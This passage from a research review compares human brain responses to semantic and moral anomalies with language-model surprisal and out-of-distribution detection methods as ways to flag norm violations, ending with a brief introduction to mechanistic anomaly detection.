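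Bohan also studied people who had no warning. In one experiment, 21 students read short stories while a camera tracked their eyes. In one story, hijackers force a plane to land and the authorities negotiate with the "scared and desperate hostages" instead of the hijackers. The students answered 90% of the comprehension questions correctly, so they were following the stories. Afterwards, Bohan pointed out the anomalies and asked which they had noticed while reading. They said they had noticed 39%, which may be too high, because an error seems obvious once somebody has pointed it out.

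Readers often miss anomalies even when they are told to look for them. In Bohan's three other eye-tracking experiments, readers given this instruction reported between 31% and 50% of the anomalies. Readers also notice fewer when they hurry. In a 1997 study that Bohan cites, the detection rate was 33% when the instructions emphasised accuracy and 18% when they emphasised speed.

### What the brain does when a reader misses an anomaly

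Bohan recorded the EEG of 27 people as they read 220 two-sentence stories, to compare brain responses to caught and missed anomalies. Each person's set contained 90 anomalies that were hard to spot and 40 obvious ones, such as washing the floor with a bucket of mud. The second sentence of each story appeared one word at a time, at half-second intervals. Readers pressed a "No Sense" button as soon as they noticed something wrong, then explained the problem aloud, so a lucky press did not count as a detection.

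Readers caught 98% of the obvious anomalies and 73% of the hard ones. The rate for hard anomalies is well above those in the eye-tracking experiments, perhaps because each word appeared alone on the screen and readers could not skim over it. They also had good reason to expect anomalies, since 59% of the stories contained one.

The obvious anomalies produced an N400 followed by a late positivity. The hard ones produced no N400 whether or not readers caught them, and they produced a late positivity only when caught. Between 500 and 900 milliseconds, the voltage along the midline of the head averaged 8.3 microvolts for caught anomalies, 6.7 for sensible words and 5.0 for missed anomalies. Part of the late positivity may reflect the task, because readers who noticed an anomaly had to press a button and prepare an explanation.

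Averaging caught and missed anomalies together can mislead. If Bohan had ignored the readers' reports and averaged all the hard anomalies, 73% of them caught and 27% missed, the result would have been about 7.4 microvolts. The effect would have shrunk from 1.6 microvolts to 0.7, and it would have been impossible to tell whether every anomaly produced a weak response or most produced a strong one. When Bohan reanalysed one of the eye-tracking experiments without separating caught from missed anomalies, most of the signs of disrupted reading disappeared.

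Bohan found a hint that the brain might register anomalies that readers never report. Between 200 and 500 milliseconds, the voltage was slightly more negative for missed anomalies than for sensible words. But the difference was of borderline significance, its location on the head did not match a typical N400, and it did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with spoken stories. *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness* (Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues, 2011), which apparently reports the same experiment, concludes that there was no evidence of unconscious detection. It argues that readers who miss a hard anomaly don't use the part of the word's meaning that would reveal it.

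The missing N400 seems to depend on the language. *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing* (Tune, Schlesewsky and colleagues, 2014) reports a German version of the experiment, in which hard anomalies that listeners caught produced both an N400 and a late positivity. Matching experiments in German and English again showed the difference between the languages. A missing N400 is therefore not a general sign that someone has failed to notice an anomaly.

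### Accuracy when someone asks for a judgement

People do much better when they have to judge every item and the violations are clear. In the Chinese experiment *Semantic Processing Persists despite Anomalous Syntactic Category*, participants accurately classified 89.2% of senseless sentences and 87.7% of correct ones. In *Residential Mobility Decreases Neural Responses to Social Norm Violation*, 40 students judged whether 90 sentences made sense, and every student scored above 80%.

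Liang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of perceived social support on detection of social norm violation*, also asked students to decide quickly whether a behaviour violated a norm. They used a questionnaire to select students who felt either strongly or weakly supported by the people around them, and analysed data from 26 of each. The students read about 53 behaviours, each in one setting where it is acceptable and one where it is not, such as singing in a concert hall and in a library. They pressed one key for appropriate behaviour and another for a violation.

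Among students who felt weakly supported, violations produced a larger N400 than acceptable behaviour. At electrodes on the sides of the head, violations also produced a larger N1, a negative deflection about a tenth of a second after the word. Students who felt well supported showed neither difference reliably. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or response time. Liang and colleagues conclude that both groups could judge the behaviours accurately, but that those who felt unsupported processed the violations more deeply.

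The cases were probably too easy to reveal a difference in accuracy, because the researchers had removed ambiguous behaviours beforehand. The response times are also a poor measure of how quickly people noticed violations. The behaviour word appeared for 400 milliseconds, and the students waited another 800 before the response screen appeared. They could have made up their minds by then, so their response times mostly measured how fast they could carry out a decision. Even so, the well-supported students, like the Japanese students in the previous section, judged norm violations well without a detectable N400 effect as a group.

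*Moral Thin-Slicing* (2024) reports that people reliably identified moral transgressions in scenes shown for less than a tenth of a second, and that their judgements resembled those of people with unlimited viewing time. The judgement itself may take longer than the viewing, because the brain goes on processing a picture after it disappears. The study was about physical harm, which is easier to see at a glance than a broken promise.

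### Reading one person's moral reaction from a single trial

If a brain response reliably marked a violation, a computer should be able to detect it in a single trial. Gherman and Zander (2025) tested this in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, hoping that chatbots could one day learn from their users' brain activity. They used questionnaires to select participants with egalitarian views on race, immigration, gender and sexuality, and analysed data from 13 of them.

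Participants watched 16 news clips of about a minute each. After each clip they read ten comments, one word at a time, in which the last word determined the moral position. After a clip about the treatment of women in Iran, for example, one comment said that women who do not cover their heads should be "imprisoned", and another said that women deserve more "independence". Participants then indicated whether they agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. In a separate task they judged 160 factual statements, such as "A baby cat is called a puppy".

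For each participant, the researchers averaged the voltage at each of 64 electrodes in each of 12 consecutive windows, from 200 to 800 milliseconds after the critical word, which gave 768 numbers per trial. They trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of these numbers, on 80% of the trials and kept the other 20% for a final test. For the cross-validated figures in the table, they used only the 80%, repeatedly training the classifier on four fifths of those trials and using it to predict the remaining fifth.

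| Distinction | Cross-validated accuracy | Accuracy in the final test | Participants reliably above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally charged or neutral word | 78% | 76% | 13 of 13 |
| Comment fits or clashes with the reader's values | 49% | 52% | 1 of 13 |
| True or false statement | 66% | 62% | 12 of 13 |

Guessing would be right about half the time. Gherman and Zander counted a participant as reliably above chance only if accuracy exceeded the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval around guessing. That limit is about 57% for the roughly 115 to 145 trials per person in cross-validation. It would be about 65% for the final test, which had only about 30 trials per person, so the final scores are weak evidence about any one individual.

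The 78% does not measure how well the classifier detected violations, because the "moral" words included ones that participants approved of. Every moral word also ended a comment, followed a cross on the screen and came just before a decision, whereas the neutral words, such as "should" and "idea", came from earlier in the comments. The classifier may have relied on some of these differences instead of moral content.

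Comparing comments that readers accepted with those they rejected avoids this problem, because both kinds of word came last. The classifier did no better than chance on this comparison. Gherman and Zander cite an earlier analysis of other researchers' recordings, including those of the Dutch Christians and non-religious voters, which also failed to separate the two reactions on single trials. These results are what the formula above predicts, since a half-microvolt effect like the ones in the Dutch experiment would put a single violation above a single harmless word only 51% of the time.

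Decoding works somewhat better for errors. Besides the 62% to 66% for false statements, *Electroencephalogram-Based Single-Trial Detection of Language Expectation Violations in Listening to Speech* cites an earlier study that used EEG to detect a keyboard's autocorrection mistakes with about 70% accuracy. A person can report a false statement or an offensive comment far more reliably than these programs can infer it from EEG recordings.

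### When people disagree about the norm

A reader who misses the error in the Moses question will usually accept the correction. After Bohan's EEG experiment, every participant said they understood each anomaly once they saw the explanation. But someone who sees nothing wrong with eating on a train may know exactly what happened and still disagree that it was a violation. More attention or a better brain recording would not resolve that disagreement.

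Disagreement among people limits how often any detector can match their judgments. If a share p of people consider an act a violation, a detector that gives everyone the same answer can agree with at most p or 1 − p of them, whichever is larger. For example, if 98%, 80% and 55% of people consider three hypothetical acts violations, a detector that flags all three agrees with people 78% of the time on average, the highest rate possible. The remaining 22% count as errors only because people disagree with one another.

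Asking about normative expectations helps in some cases. People may disagree about whether eating on a train is wrong but agree that most passengers would disapprove, and that belief is either true or false. But if the passengers are evenly divided, there is no single correct answer. Reporting how many people object, and who they are, is then more accurate than labeling the act a violation or not.

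People agree strongly about clear cases. Before their experiment, Liang and colleagues asked 51 students to rate each behaviour from 1 (strongly conforming) to 7 (strongly violating). The violations averaged 6.67 (SD 0.82) and the acceptable behaviours averaged 1.46 (SD 1.01), so most ratings must have been near the ends of the scale. But the researchers had chosen clear-cut behaviours and surveyed only students, so these figures probably overstate agreement about everyday norms.

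Agreement was lower in Gherman and Zander's experiment, even though they had chosen people with similar values. Participants gave an answer the researchers did not expect, or said they were uncertain, on 10.5% of the moral trials and 5.7% of the factual trials. If these responses were independent across participants, two people would both give the expected answer to about 80% of the moral comments and 89% of the factual statements. Not all of these responses reflect disagreement, because the instructions told people to choose "uncertain" if they had not understood a word or had stopped paying attention.

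People's backgrounds can matter more when violations are milder. In an online survey of 175 people in China, *Residential Mobility* found that women who had moved home more often rated weak norm violations as more acceptable. The correlation was 0.32, so moving accounted statistically for about 10% of the variation in the women's ratings. Men showed no such relationship. The researchers acknowledge that these ratings could reflect either poorer detection or greater tolerance, but they favour poorer detection because of the smaller N400 in their experiment on moving home. However, other groups have recognised violations without a larger N400.

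### A human benchmark

People set a different standard on each of four measures, and a single accuracy figure would hide this.

| Measure | Human performance | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Average brain responses often differ within 200 to 400 milliseconds. A view of under 100 milliseconds can be enough to recognise physical harm. | Neither figure is the time a person needs to reach a decision. |
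| Misses | About 2% for obvious anomalies, 11% for senseless sentences in a judgement task, and 27% to 69% for anomalies that suit the general context. | All of these are semantic violations. |
| False alarms | About 2% to 12%. | The rate depends on the wording of the answers and on how many violations people expect. |
| Agreement | Close to unanimous on clear norm violations, and roughly 80% between two like-minded people on charged comments. | The samples were small and mostly students, and the 80% is an estimate. |

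The largest gap is that none of these experiments measured how often people overlook a norm violation when they are reading for some other purpose, such as summarising a colleague's emails. Liang and colleagues' students, for example, knew they had to judge every item, including singing in a library. Bohan's unwarned readers missed at least 61% of the hard semantic anomalies, but norm violations may be easier to notice because they can provoke an emotional reaction, or harder because the sentences describing them make sense.

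## How improbable a violation looks to a language model

A language model computes a probability for every token in a text, whatever its task. Low probability is a fairly good sign of senseless wording but a much worse sign of wrongdoing. If wrongful acts were reliably improbable, a program could search a long report for them without anyone having to judge each sentence.

### Surprisal

In bits, the surprisal of a word is

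S = −log₂ P(word | context)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model reads "She waits for the light to turn" and gives "green" a probability of 1/2 and "hungry" a probability of one in a million. Each extra bit of surprisal means half the probability, so "green" has a surprisal of 1 bit. "Hungry" has a surprisal of about 20 bits, because halving 1 about 20 times gives a millionth.

When a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals, so longer words tend to score higher. Some researchers correct for this by averaging over the tokens, while others use only the first token. Figures from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

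A word's surprisal also depends only on the text before it. In "She picked up the bag and left. It belonged to the man asleep beside her," nothing in the first sentence marks the act as a theft, and every word of the second may be fairly predictable. A detector that looks for one improbable word could miss the theft.

### Surprisal and the N400

Surprisal resembles the N400 more closely than it resembles the other brain response described earlier, since the N400 also grows as a word becomes less predictable. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2020) used two recurrent neural networks, an older type of language model, to compute the surprisal of the critical words in sentences from eleven published N400 experiments. Where the original experiments had found a difference in the N400, surprisal usually showed a matching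 difference. For example, prosecutors accuse defendants more typically than they accuse sheriffs, and "sheriffs" produced both a larger N400 and a higher surprisal.

Surprisal no longer matched the N400 for sentences with words such as "few". In people, "defendants" produced a larger N400 after "few prosecutors accuse" than after "most prosecutors accuse", but its surprisal did not differ reliably between the two in either network. Newer models may do better, but the failure is relevant to norms because a word such as "not" or "without" can determine whether an act is wrong.

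Later work used stronger models. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, compared surprisal from OpenAI's GPT-3 with measures of how similar a word's meaning is to its context, and concluded that surprisal explains several N400 effects. The N400 may not increase linearly with surprisal, however. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* found that surprisal predicts the N400 better than raw probability does. A version of surprisal that rises more slowly at high values did substantially better than plain surprisal on three of six datasets, and plain surprisal did better on one. If the N400 does level off, an increase in surprisal from 15 to 20 bits adds less to it than an increase from 5 to 10.

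Surprisal does not capture every influence on the N400. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* adds a term for agent preference, people's tendency to assume that a noun names whoever performs the action. In a comparison of statistical models for German sentences, the model with both terms received 70% of the weight and the model with surprisal alone received 18%. The effect of surprisal was still about six times as large as that of agent preference.

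When people read stories, moral violations stood out in the late positivity, so it matters more for wrongdoing than the N400 does. *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (2025) compares listeners' EEG recordings with surprisal from Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes speech as input. Higher surprisal went with a more negative voltage between 300 and 600 milliseconds (p = .002) but did not reliably predict the voltage between 600 and 1,000 milliseconds (p = .229). Surprisal may therefore correspond to the N400, which is less informative about wrongdoing.

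### GPT-3's surprisal at senseless and wrongful words

Meng and colleagues used davinci-002, a text-completion version of GPT-3, to compute surprisal for the critical words in their experiment. The same sentence was senseless, wrongful or neutral depending on the sentence before it. Because the critical words were identical in all three versions, neither their length nor their general frequency can explain the differences.

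| Version | Mean surprisal (bits) | Standard deviation | Probability at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic violation | 12.04 | 4.78 | About 1 in 4,200 |
| Moral violation | 8.14 | 4.09 | About 1 in 280 |
| Neutral | 6.32 | 3.52 | About 1 in 80 |

All three averages differed significantly, although the gap between moral violations and neutral sentences was small (p = .010). As with the brain recordings, a significant difference in averages does not guarantee a good detector, and here the standard deviations are larger than that gap.

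Meng and colleagues did not report an AUROC, but their means and standard deviations are enough for an estimate. The calculation here is new and is not one of their results. It treats the scores in each condition as normally distributed and the two scores in a pair as independent. The chance that a random score from group 1 exceeds a random score from group 2 is then

AUROC = Φ((mean₁ − mean₂) / √(SD₁² + SD₂²))

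where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For semantic violations against neutral sentences, the difference is 5.72 bits and the square root is 5.94, so the AUROC is Φ(0.96), or about 0.83.

| Comparison | Difference in means (bits) | Estimated AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic violation above neutral | 5.72 | 0.83 |
| Moral violation above neutral | 1.82 | 0.63 |
| Semantic violation above moral violation | 3.90 | 0.73 |

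An AUROC of 0.63 is closer to chance than to what a useful detector would score. With a threshold of 12 bits, the detector would catch about half of the semantic violations and 17% of the moral ones, while flagging 5% of the neutral sentences. Catching 80% of the moral violations would require lowering the threshold to about 4.7 bits, which would also flag 68% of the neutral sentences. The third row of the table also implies that reviewers working down a list sorted by surprisal would tend to reach the semantic violations before the moral ones.

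These figures are approximate, partly because the bell curve puts about 4% of the neutral scores below zero, and surprisal cannot be negative. The detector would do somewhat better if it could compare each wrongful sentence with its neutral version. If the two versions' scores had a correlation of 0.5, the wrongful one would score higher about 68% of the time. But a program reading real emails has no neutral versions to compare them with.

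The small gap in surprisal between moral violations and neutral sentences may reflect only implausibility, not wrongness, because people also found the wrongful events less plausible. Average plausibility fell from 4.70 for neutral sentences to 1.64 for semantic violations, while surprisal rose by 5.72 bits, or about 1.9 bits per point of plausibility. At that rate, the moral violations, with an average plausibility of 2.73, should have had about 3.7 bits more surprisal than the neutral sentences, but they had only 1.8 bits more. This estimate is rough because it uses only three averages, but it suggests that implausibility could account for all of the extra surprisal.

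A better test would compare wrongful acts with harmless acts that people find equally plausible, again with identical critical words. Higher surprisal for the wrongful acts would be evidence that the model's probabilities reflect something about norms beyond implausibility. The test should also include common wrongful acts, such as crossing on red.

The brain recordings also show a mismatch between surprisal and the N400 for moral violations. Across individual trials, each extra bit of surprisal went with a voltage about 0.12 microvolts lower in the N400 window (p < .001). At that rate, semantic violations should have lowered the voltage by about 0.7 microvolts compared with neutral sentences. The measured drop of 0.38 was not significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from a drop of 1.07 to a rise of 0.30, so the prediction may well be right. Moral violations should have lowered the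 voltage by about 0.2 microvolts. Instead, it was roughly 0.8 microvolts higher than for neutral sentences, probably because the late positivity had already begun.

### What else makes a word improbable

A word can be improbable because the event is unexpected or because the wording is. If a word can describe only one of the events that might come next, its probability is the product of two others:

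P(word | context) = P(event | context) × P(word | event, context)

The first factor is the chance that the writer describes this event next, and the second is the chance that the writer uses this word for it. Surprisal is then the sum of a part for the event and a part for the wording. With invented probabilities, the two parts might look like this in a story about a boy at a railway station:

| What the story says next | Event (bits) | Wording (bits) | Surprisal (bits) |
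|---|---|---|---|
| He "stole" a bag | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| He "purloined" a bag | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| He "procured" a bag from a shop | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The theft described in plain words has the lowest surprisal of the three, lower than a harmless purchase described in stiff language. A detector that flagged everything above 8 bits would flag a theft only if it was described in unusual words.

The event part depends on how often people write about an event in that kind of text, rather than how often it happens in the world. People write about crime far more than about uneventful walks home, and a detective novel is expected to include a murder even though murders are rare in most towns. Norms influence these probabilities only indirectly, through how often people break them and how readily others write about the violations.

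Surprisal also separates kinds of nonsense that people consider equally unlikely. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) uses 70 beginnings of event descriptions, each with several endings. For example, "Washing your hair with" could end in "shampoo" (probable), "detergent" (improbable), "a rainbow" (impossible) or "applause" (inconceivable). Fifty people rated how likely someone was to do each thing, on a scale from 0 to 100.

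| Ending | Average human rating | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | 92.2 | Lowest |
| Improbable | 45.6 | Higher |
| Impossible | 5.0 | Higher still |
| Inconceivable | 4.2 | Highest of the four |

People's ratings for the impossible and the inconceivable events did not differ reliably, but surprisal did in all five neural models the researchers tested, from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Word frequency cannot explain the result, because the inconceivable endings were more common in ordinary text than the others, which should have lowered their surprisal. A model based on counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate the four categories, so the neural models had evidently learned more than which words occur together.

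This result is impressive as a test of what models learn from text, but it counts against using surprisal to detect norm violations. Washing one's hair with applause wrongs nobody, so the events with the highest surprisal in this experiment would all be false alarms.

Grammar also affects surprisal. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) compared variations on sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water". They replaced "cold water" with "cold beer" (less common), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd but drinkable) or "cold laptops" (senseless). They wrote 50 sentences of each kind and measured each sentence's total surprisal in eight models.

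The researchers reasoned that ungrammatical sentences should stand out if probability is a good measure of grammar. Instead, the senseless sentences had significantly higher surprisal than the ungrammatical ones in all eight models. The odd but drinkable kind scored about as high as the ungrammatical kind in seven models and higher in the eighth. Leivada and colleagues compare using surprisal to test grammar to judging how salty a dish is from a diner's grimace, which too much oregano could also cause.

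They object to a popular method in which researchers compare two sentences that differ only in grammar and check which one the model makes more probable. Defenders of the method argue that careful matching removes other causes of a difference in probability. Both sides can be right, because a matched pair can show that grammar affects probability even though nobody could infer a grammatical error from one sentence's surprisal. With norms, too, a well-matched experiment might show that wrongness raises surprisal a little, but surprisal could still be useless for finding wrongdoing in an unfamiliar text.

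Norm violations are also harder to detect from probability because they are nearly always possible. Leivada and colleagues cite earlier work by Kauf and colleagues, in which models consistently assigned a higher probability to "The teacher bought the laptop" than to "The laptop bought the teacher". The models less consistently favored likely events over unlikely ones, such as a nanny tutoring a boy over a boy tutoring a nanny. Bribery and bullying are more like the tutoring example, because nothing about them is physically or logically odd.

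### When the context makes a violation look probable

People overlook the error in the Moses question because Moses fits the story, and context can distort a model's probabilities in a similar way. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied coherence illusions, in which a text seems coherent because an earlier word happens to match a later one. The researchers tested ten language models on short Dutch stories from experiments with human readers. In one story, Megan eats a piece of fruit at a hotel, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The researchers varied what she had eaten and what she had not.

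| What happened the day before | Does "again ... an apple" make sense? | Surprisal of "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| She ate an apple, but not a second apple | Yes | Lowest |
| She ate an apple, but not a pear | Yes | Second lowest |
| She ate a pear, but not an apple | No | Second highest |
| She ate a pear, but not a second pear | No | Highest |

The third row shows the illusion. Megan had not eaten an apple, so "again" is wrong, but mentioning an apple made the word more probable than in the fourth row. All these differences were significant in every model. The illusion was only partial, because the incoherent stories still had higher surprisal than the coherent ones. Surprisal in the two models that the researchers compared with eye-tracking data also predicted how long people looked at the critical words, so the models' probabilities corresponded to reading difficulty.

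Mentioning the apple in the third row lowered the surprisal even though Megan did not eat it in the story. A text that forbids an act also has to mention it. If a report contains "The manager told him not to take the cash" and later "He took the cash", the first sentence probably makes "cash" more predictable in the second. Stating a rule could therefore lower the surprisal of a breach, whereas a person would judge the breach more harshly because of the explicit warning. Takmaz and colleagues did not test stories about rules.

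### The pull towards an ideal

So far, surprisal seems to measure what writers usually say and to reflect norms as a side effect. Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*, found evidence that models' answers also lean towards what is good. Their approach follows Bear and Knobe, who found that the amount of television people consider "normal" falls between the average and the ideal.

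In one experiment, researchers told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called "glubbing". The prompt listed how many hours each of a hundred people spent glubbing, with a grade from A+ to D− for each person. The hours were drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 15. The researchers then asked the model to pick a sample number of hours, and repeated this a hundred times for each grading scheme. They also asked separately for the average, to check that the model could work it out.

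| Who received the best grades | Average according to GPT-4 | Mean of the numbers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| People with many hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| People with few hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| People near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

The picks moved towards the better grades even though the model reported the average correctly. The shift was much larger when fewer hours were better. In another version, which had two clusters of people instead of one, the picks again moved further down (to 41.3) than up (to 47.4).

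The researchers then tested 500 real topics, such as hours of television per day. For each one, they asked the model separately for the average, the ideal and a single sample. In GPT-4, 304 of the 444 usable samples (68%) fell on the ideal side of the average, where chance would give 50%. They also compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions.

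| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61% | 72% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 73% | 78% |

Every base model except the smallest showed a significant lean towards the ideal, so the lean seems to come at least partly from ordinary text. Instruction tuning strengthened it in all five pairs.

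Skewed distributions could explain some of the shift on real topics. For example, a few heavy viewers may raise the average amount of television watched above the most common amount. The ideal amount is also below the average, so a model that simply gave the most common amount would appear to lean towards the ideal. The experiment with glubbing is better evidence, because its main version used a symmetrical distribution. The model's ideals may also differ from people's. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge that, across topics, the size of the shift in the model had practically no correlation with its size in people (−0.02).

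This lean could help a detector. If a model makes good behaviour more probable than its actual frequency, it must make some bad behaviour less probable, and so more surprising. If 60% of people at a corner cross on red and 40% wait, a model that matched these frequencies would assign 0.74 bits of surprisal to crossing and 1.32 bits to waiting, making the violation the less surprising act. If a lean towards the ideal doubled the odds of waiting, crossing would rise to 1.22 bits and waiting would fall to 0.81. The violation would then be the more surprising act, but its 1.22 bits would still be far below the 10 bits or more that a woman on stilts might receive. A lean of this size could change which of two common acts is more surprising when their probabilities are close, but it would not make a common violation more surprising than a rare and harmless event.

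It is also unclear whether the pull towards ideal answers affects surprisal when a model reads someone else's text. Sivaprasad and colleagues measured the numbers that models gave as answers, not the probabilities they assigned to words in a story about wrongdoing. A model could favour ideal answers and still accurately predict that a character in a crime novel will lie.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

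Instruction tuning could also distort surprisal by concentrating probability on one answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. Asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A every time. On some tasks of this kind, the most probable answer was more than a million times as probable as the runner-up, a gap of over 20 bits. A true 70/30 split would produce a gap of 1.2 bits.

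The effect grew with each stage of tuning. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between the requested distribution and the model's answers on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. For OLMo 2, a model whose developers have released every stage, the distance rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after three further stages of training. Extra training on text without instructions did not have this effect in another model family, Qwen2.5.

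If the same concentration occurred when a tuned model read text, an ordinary second choice could look as improbable as nonsense. That would produce many false alarms and make the lean towards an ideal hard to separate from a preference for one answer. But choosing at random is an unusual task, and the effect on ordinary sentences may be smaller. Three of the eight models that Leivada and colleagues tested were instruction-tuned, and they too gave the senseless sentences the highest surprisal and showed no reliable difference between the common and less common grammatical ones.

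A base model is still the safer choice for measuring surprisal, because its probabilities are closer to the frequencies in text. This does not make it better at judging norms, since those frequencies reflect what is common as well as what is acceptable. The tuned models in Jang and colleagues' experiments could often accurately describe a distribution in words even when their own answers did not follow it. A model may therefore have information about what people do, and perhaps about what they approve of, that is not reflected in its next-word probabilities.

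## Flagging situations that differ from normal data

Surprisal compares a sentence with all the text a model learned from. Someone reviewing a company's emails may care more about how an email differs from that company's ordinary ones. Out-of-distribution detection makes this comparison by flagging inputs that differ from a reference set of normal data. It needs no examples of wrongdoing, which is an advantage because people keep finding new ways to do wrong. But it helps detect wrongdoing only to the extent that the inputs that differ are also the ones that are wrong.

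### From a reference set to a flag

Reviewers first collect a reference set, such as a thousand emails they consider normal. A program then scores each new email by how much it differs from the set. Finally, someone chooses a threshold, often one that flags a fixed share, such as 5%, of normal emails the program has not seen before. The share stays fixed only while new normal emails resemble those in the reference set.

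One simple score, maximum softmax probability, comes from a classifier that sorts inputs into categories:

s(x) = max over c of P(c | x)

Here x is the input, c is a category, and P(c | x) is the probability the classifier gives that category. Softmax, which is also used in next-token prediction, is the formula that turns the classifier's scores into these probabilities. Suppose a classifier sorts emails into scheduling, sales and payments. If it gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, then s is the highest of these, 0.97, and the email looks normal. If it gives 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, s is only 0.40 and the email looks unlike the normal data.

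This score's weakness is that a model can be sure of the category of a foreign example. An email arranging a bribe may be so plainly about a payment that s is 0.99. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a language model that had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, uncertainty scores also accepted over 95% of the examples from one foreign dataset and over 92% from another.

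A second common score, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the model's activations instead of its answers:

D = (h − m)′ C⁻¹ (h − m)

The vector h holds the activations for the new case, and m is the average of the activations over the reference set. The covariance matrix C describes how much each coordinate varies in the reference set and how the coordinates vary together. Its inverse, C⁻¹, gives less weight to differences in directions where normal cases vary a lot. The prime turns the column of differences into a row, so the product is a single number. D is the square of the distance.

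If a model has only two activations, with a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation between them, the formula becomes D = h₁²/4 + h₂²/0.25.

| New case | Ordinary distance from the mean | D | Share of normal cases with a D at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 32% |
| (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 2.25/0.25 = 9 | 1% |

The case nearer to the mean looks stranger. The last column is based on the assumption that the normal data follow a bell curve in both directions. A threshold of about 6 then flags 5% of the normal data and, of the two cases, only (0, 1.5).

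### How a morally important change can hide

Suppose the first coordinate tracks how much money an email mentions, which varies widely, and the second tracks how unusual its wording is, which hardly varies. The case at (3, 0) could then be an employee sending herself a large sum of company money in standard business language, and the case at (0, 1.5), which the detector flags, could be someone repaying a colleague for lunch in verse. In general, moving a case a distance δ away from the mean along a direction with variance v adds δ²/v to its score. A morally important change therefore adds little to the score if it lies along a direction in which normal cases vary widely.

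This is harder in real models because they have thousands of activations. For bell-shaped data with d coordinates, D averages d and has a standard deviation of √(2d). With 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 3 8B, the standard deviation is about 90. If a violation moves the activations by three standard deviations along one direction and changes nothing else, it raises D by 9 on average, about a tenth of D's standard deviation. By this calculation, D would separate violations from harmless cases with an AUROC of about 0.53, while a detector that measured only the direction of the shift would reach 0.98.

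That direction is hard to find without examples of what one wants to detect. In Li and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, keeping only the directions that best separated familiar images from one unfamiliar set raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made other unfamiliar sets harder to detect. Sometimes no useful direction exists. A network can learn to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart without representing what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and when such a network was tested on dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of only 0.537. For the same reason, a model trained only to sort emails by topic might not represent the difference between a gift and a bribe. A general language model probably does, along with thousands of other differences.

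### When foreign data look more probable than normal data

A seemingly more principled method, which can fail, is to train a generative model on normal data and flag any input to which it assigns a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model on photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new photographs of the familiar kind and only 2.39 for the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so the model rated the house numbers as more probable than the kind of image it was trained on. The same thing happened with two other types of model, including one that predicts an image pixel by pixel, much as a language model predicts text token by token.

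Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result by noting that house-number images have roughly the same average pixel values as the training images but vary less around them. Similarly, a model of adult heights gives the greatest probability to the average height, so it would give a higher probability to a room full of people of almost exactly average height than to a typical room, although such a gathering would be very odd. In line with this explanation, making images greyer, which moves their pixels closer to the average, increased their likelihood.

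A similar failure could occur with text. In the previous section, for example, a plainly worded theft had a lower surprisal than a harmless purchase.

Better models do not necessarily solve this. As Li and colleagues point out, a likelihood describes only the normal data, while the odds that an input is foreign also depend on what foreign data look like:

P(foreign | x) / P(normal | x) = [p(x | foreign) / p(x | normal)] × [P(foreign) / P(normal)]

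They illustrate this with normal data centred on 0 and foreign data centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The model that best fits the normal data rates −3 and 3 as equally unlikely, although 3 is far more likely to be foreign. Flagging values far from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while flagging high values gives 0.92. In a test on image features, they made a model of the normal data progressively worse, and its detection of foreign images steadily improved.

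For norm violations, the missing term is p(x | foreign), the probability of the input given that it is a violation. Estimating it requires examples of violations or other knowledge of them, but out-of-distribution detection was supposed to work without either.

### Unusual processing instead of unusual inputs

A wrongful act can look ordinary even when the reasons behind it are not. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (Alignment Research Center, 2022) proposes a method for such cases, which flags when a model's internal computation differs from its computation on trusted cases. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to reveal what it has worked out.

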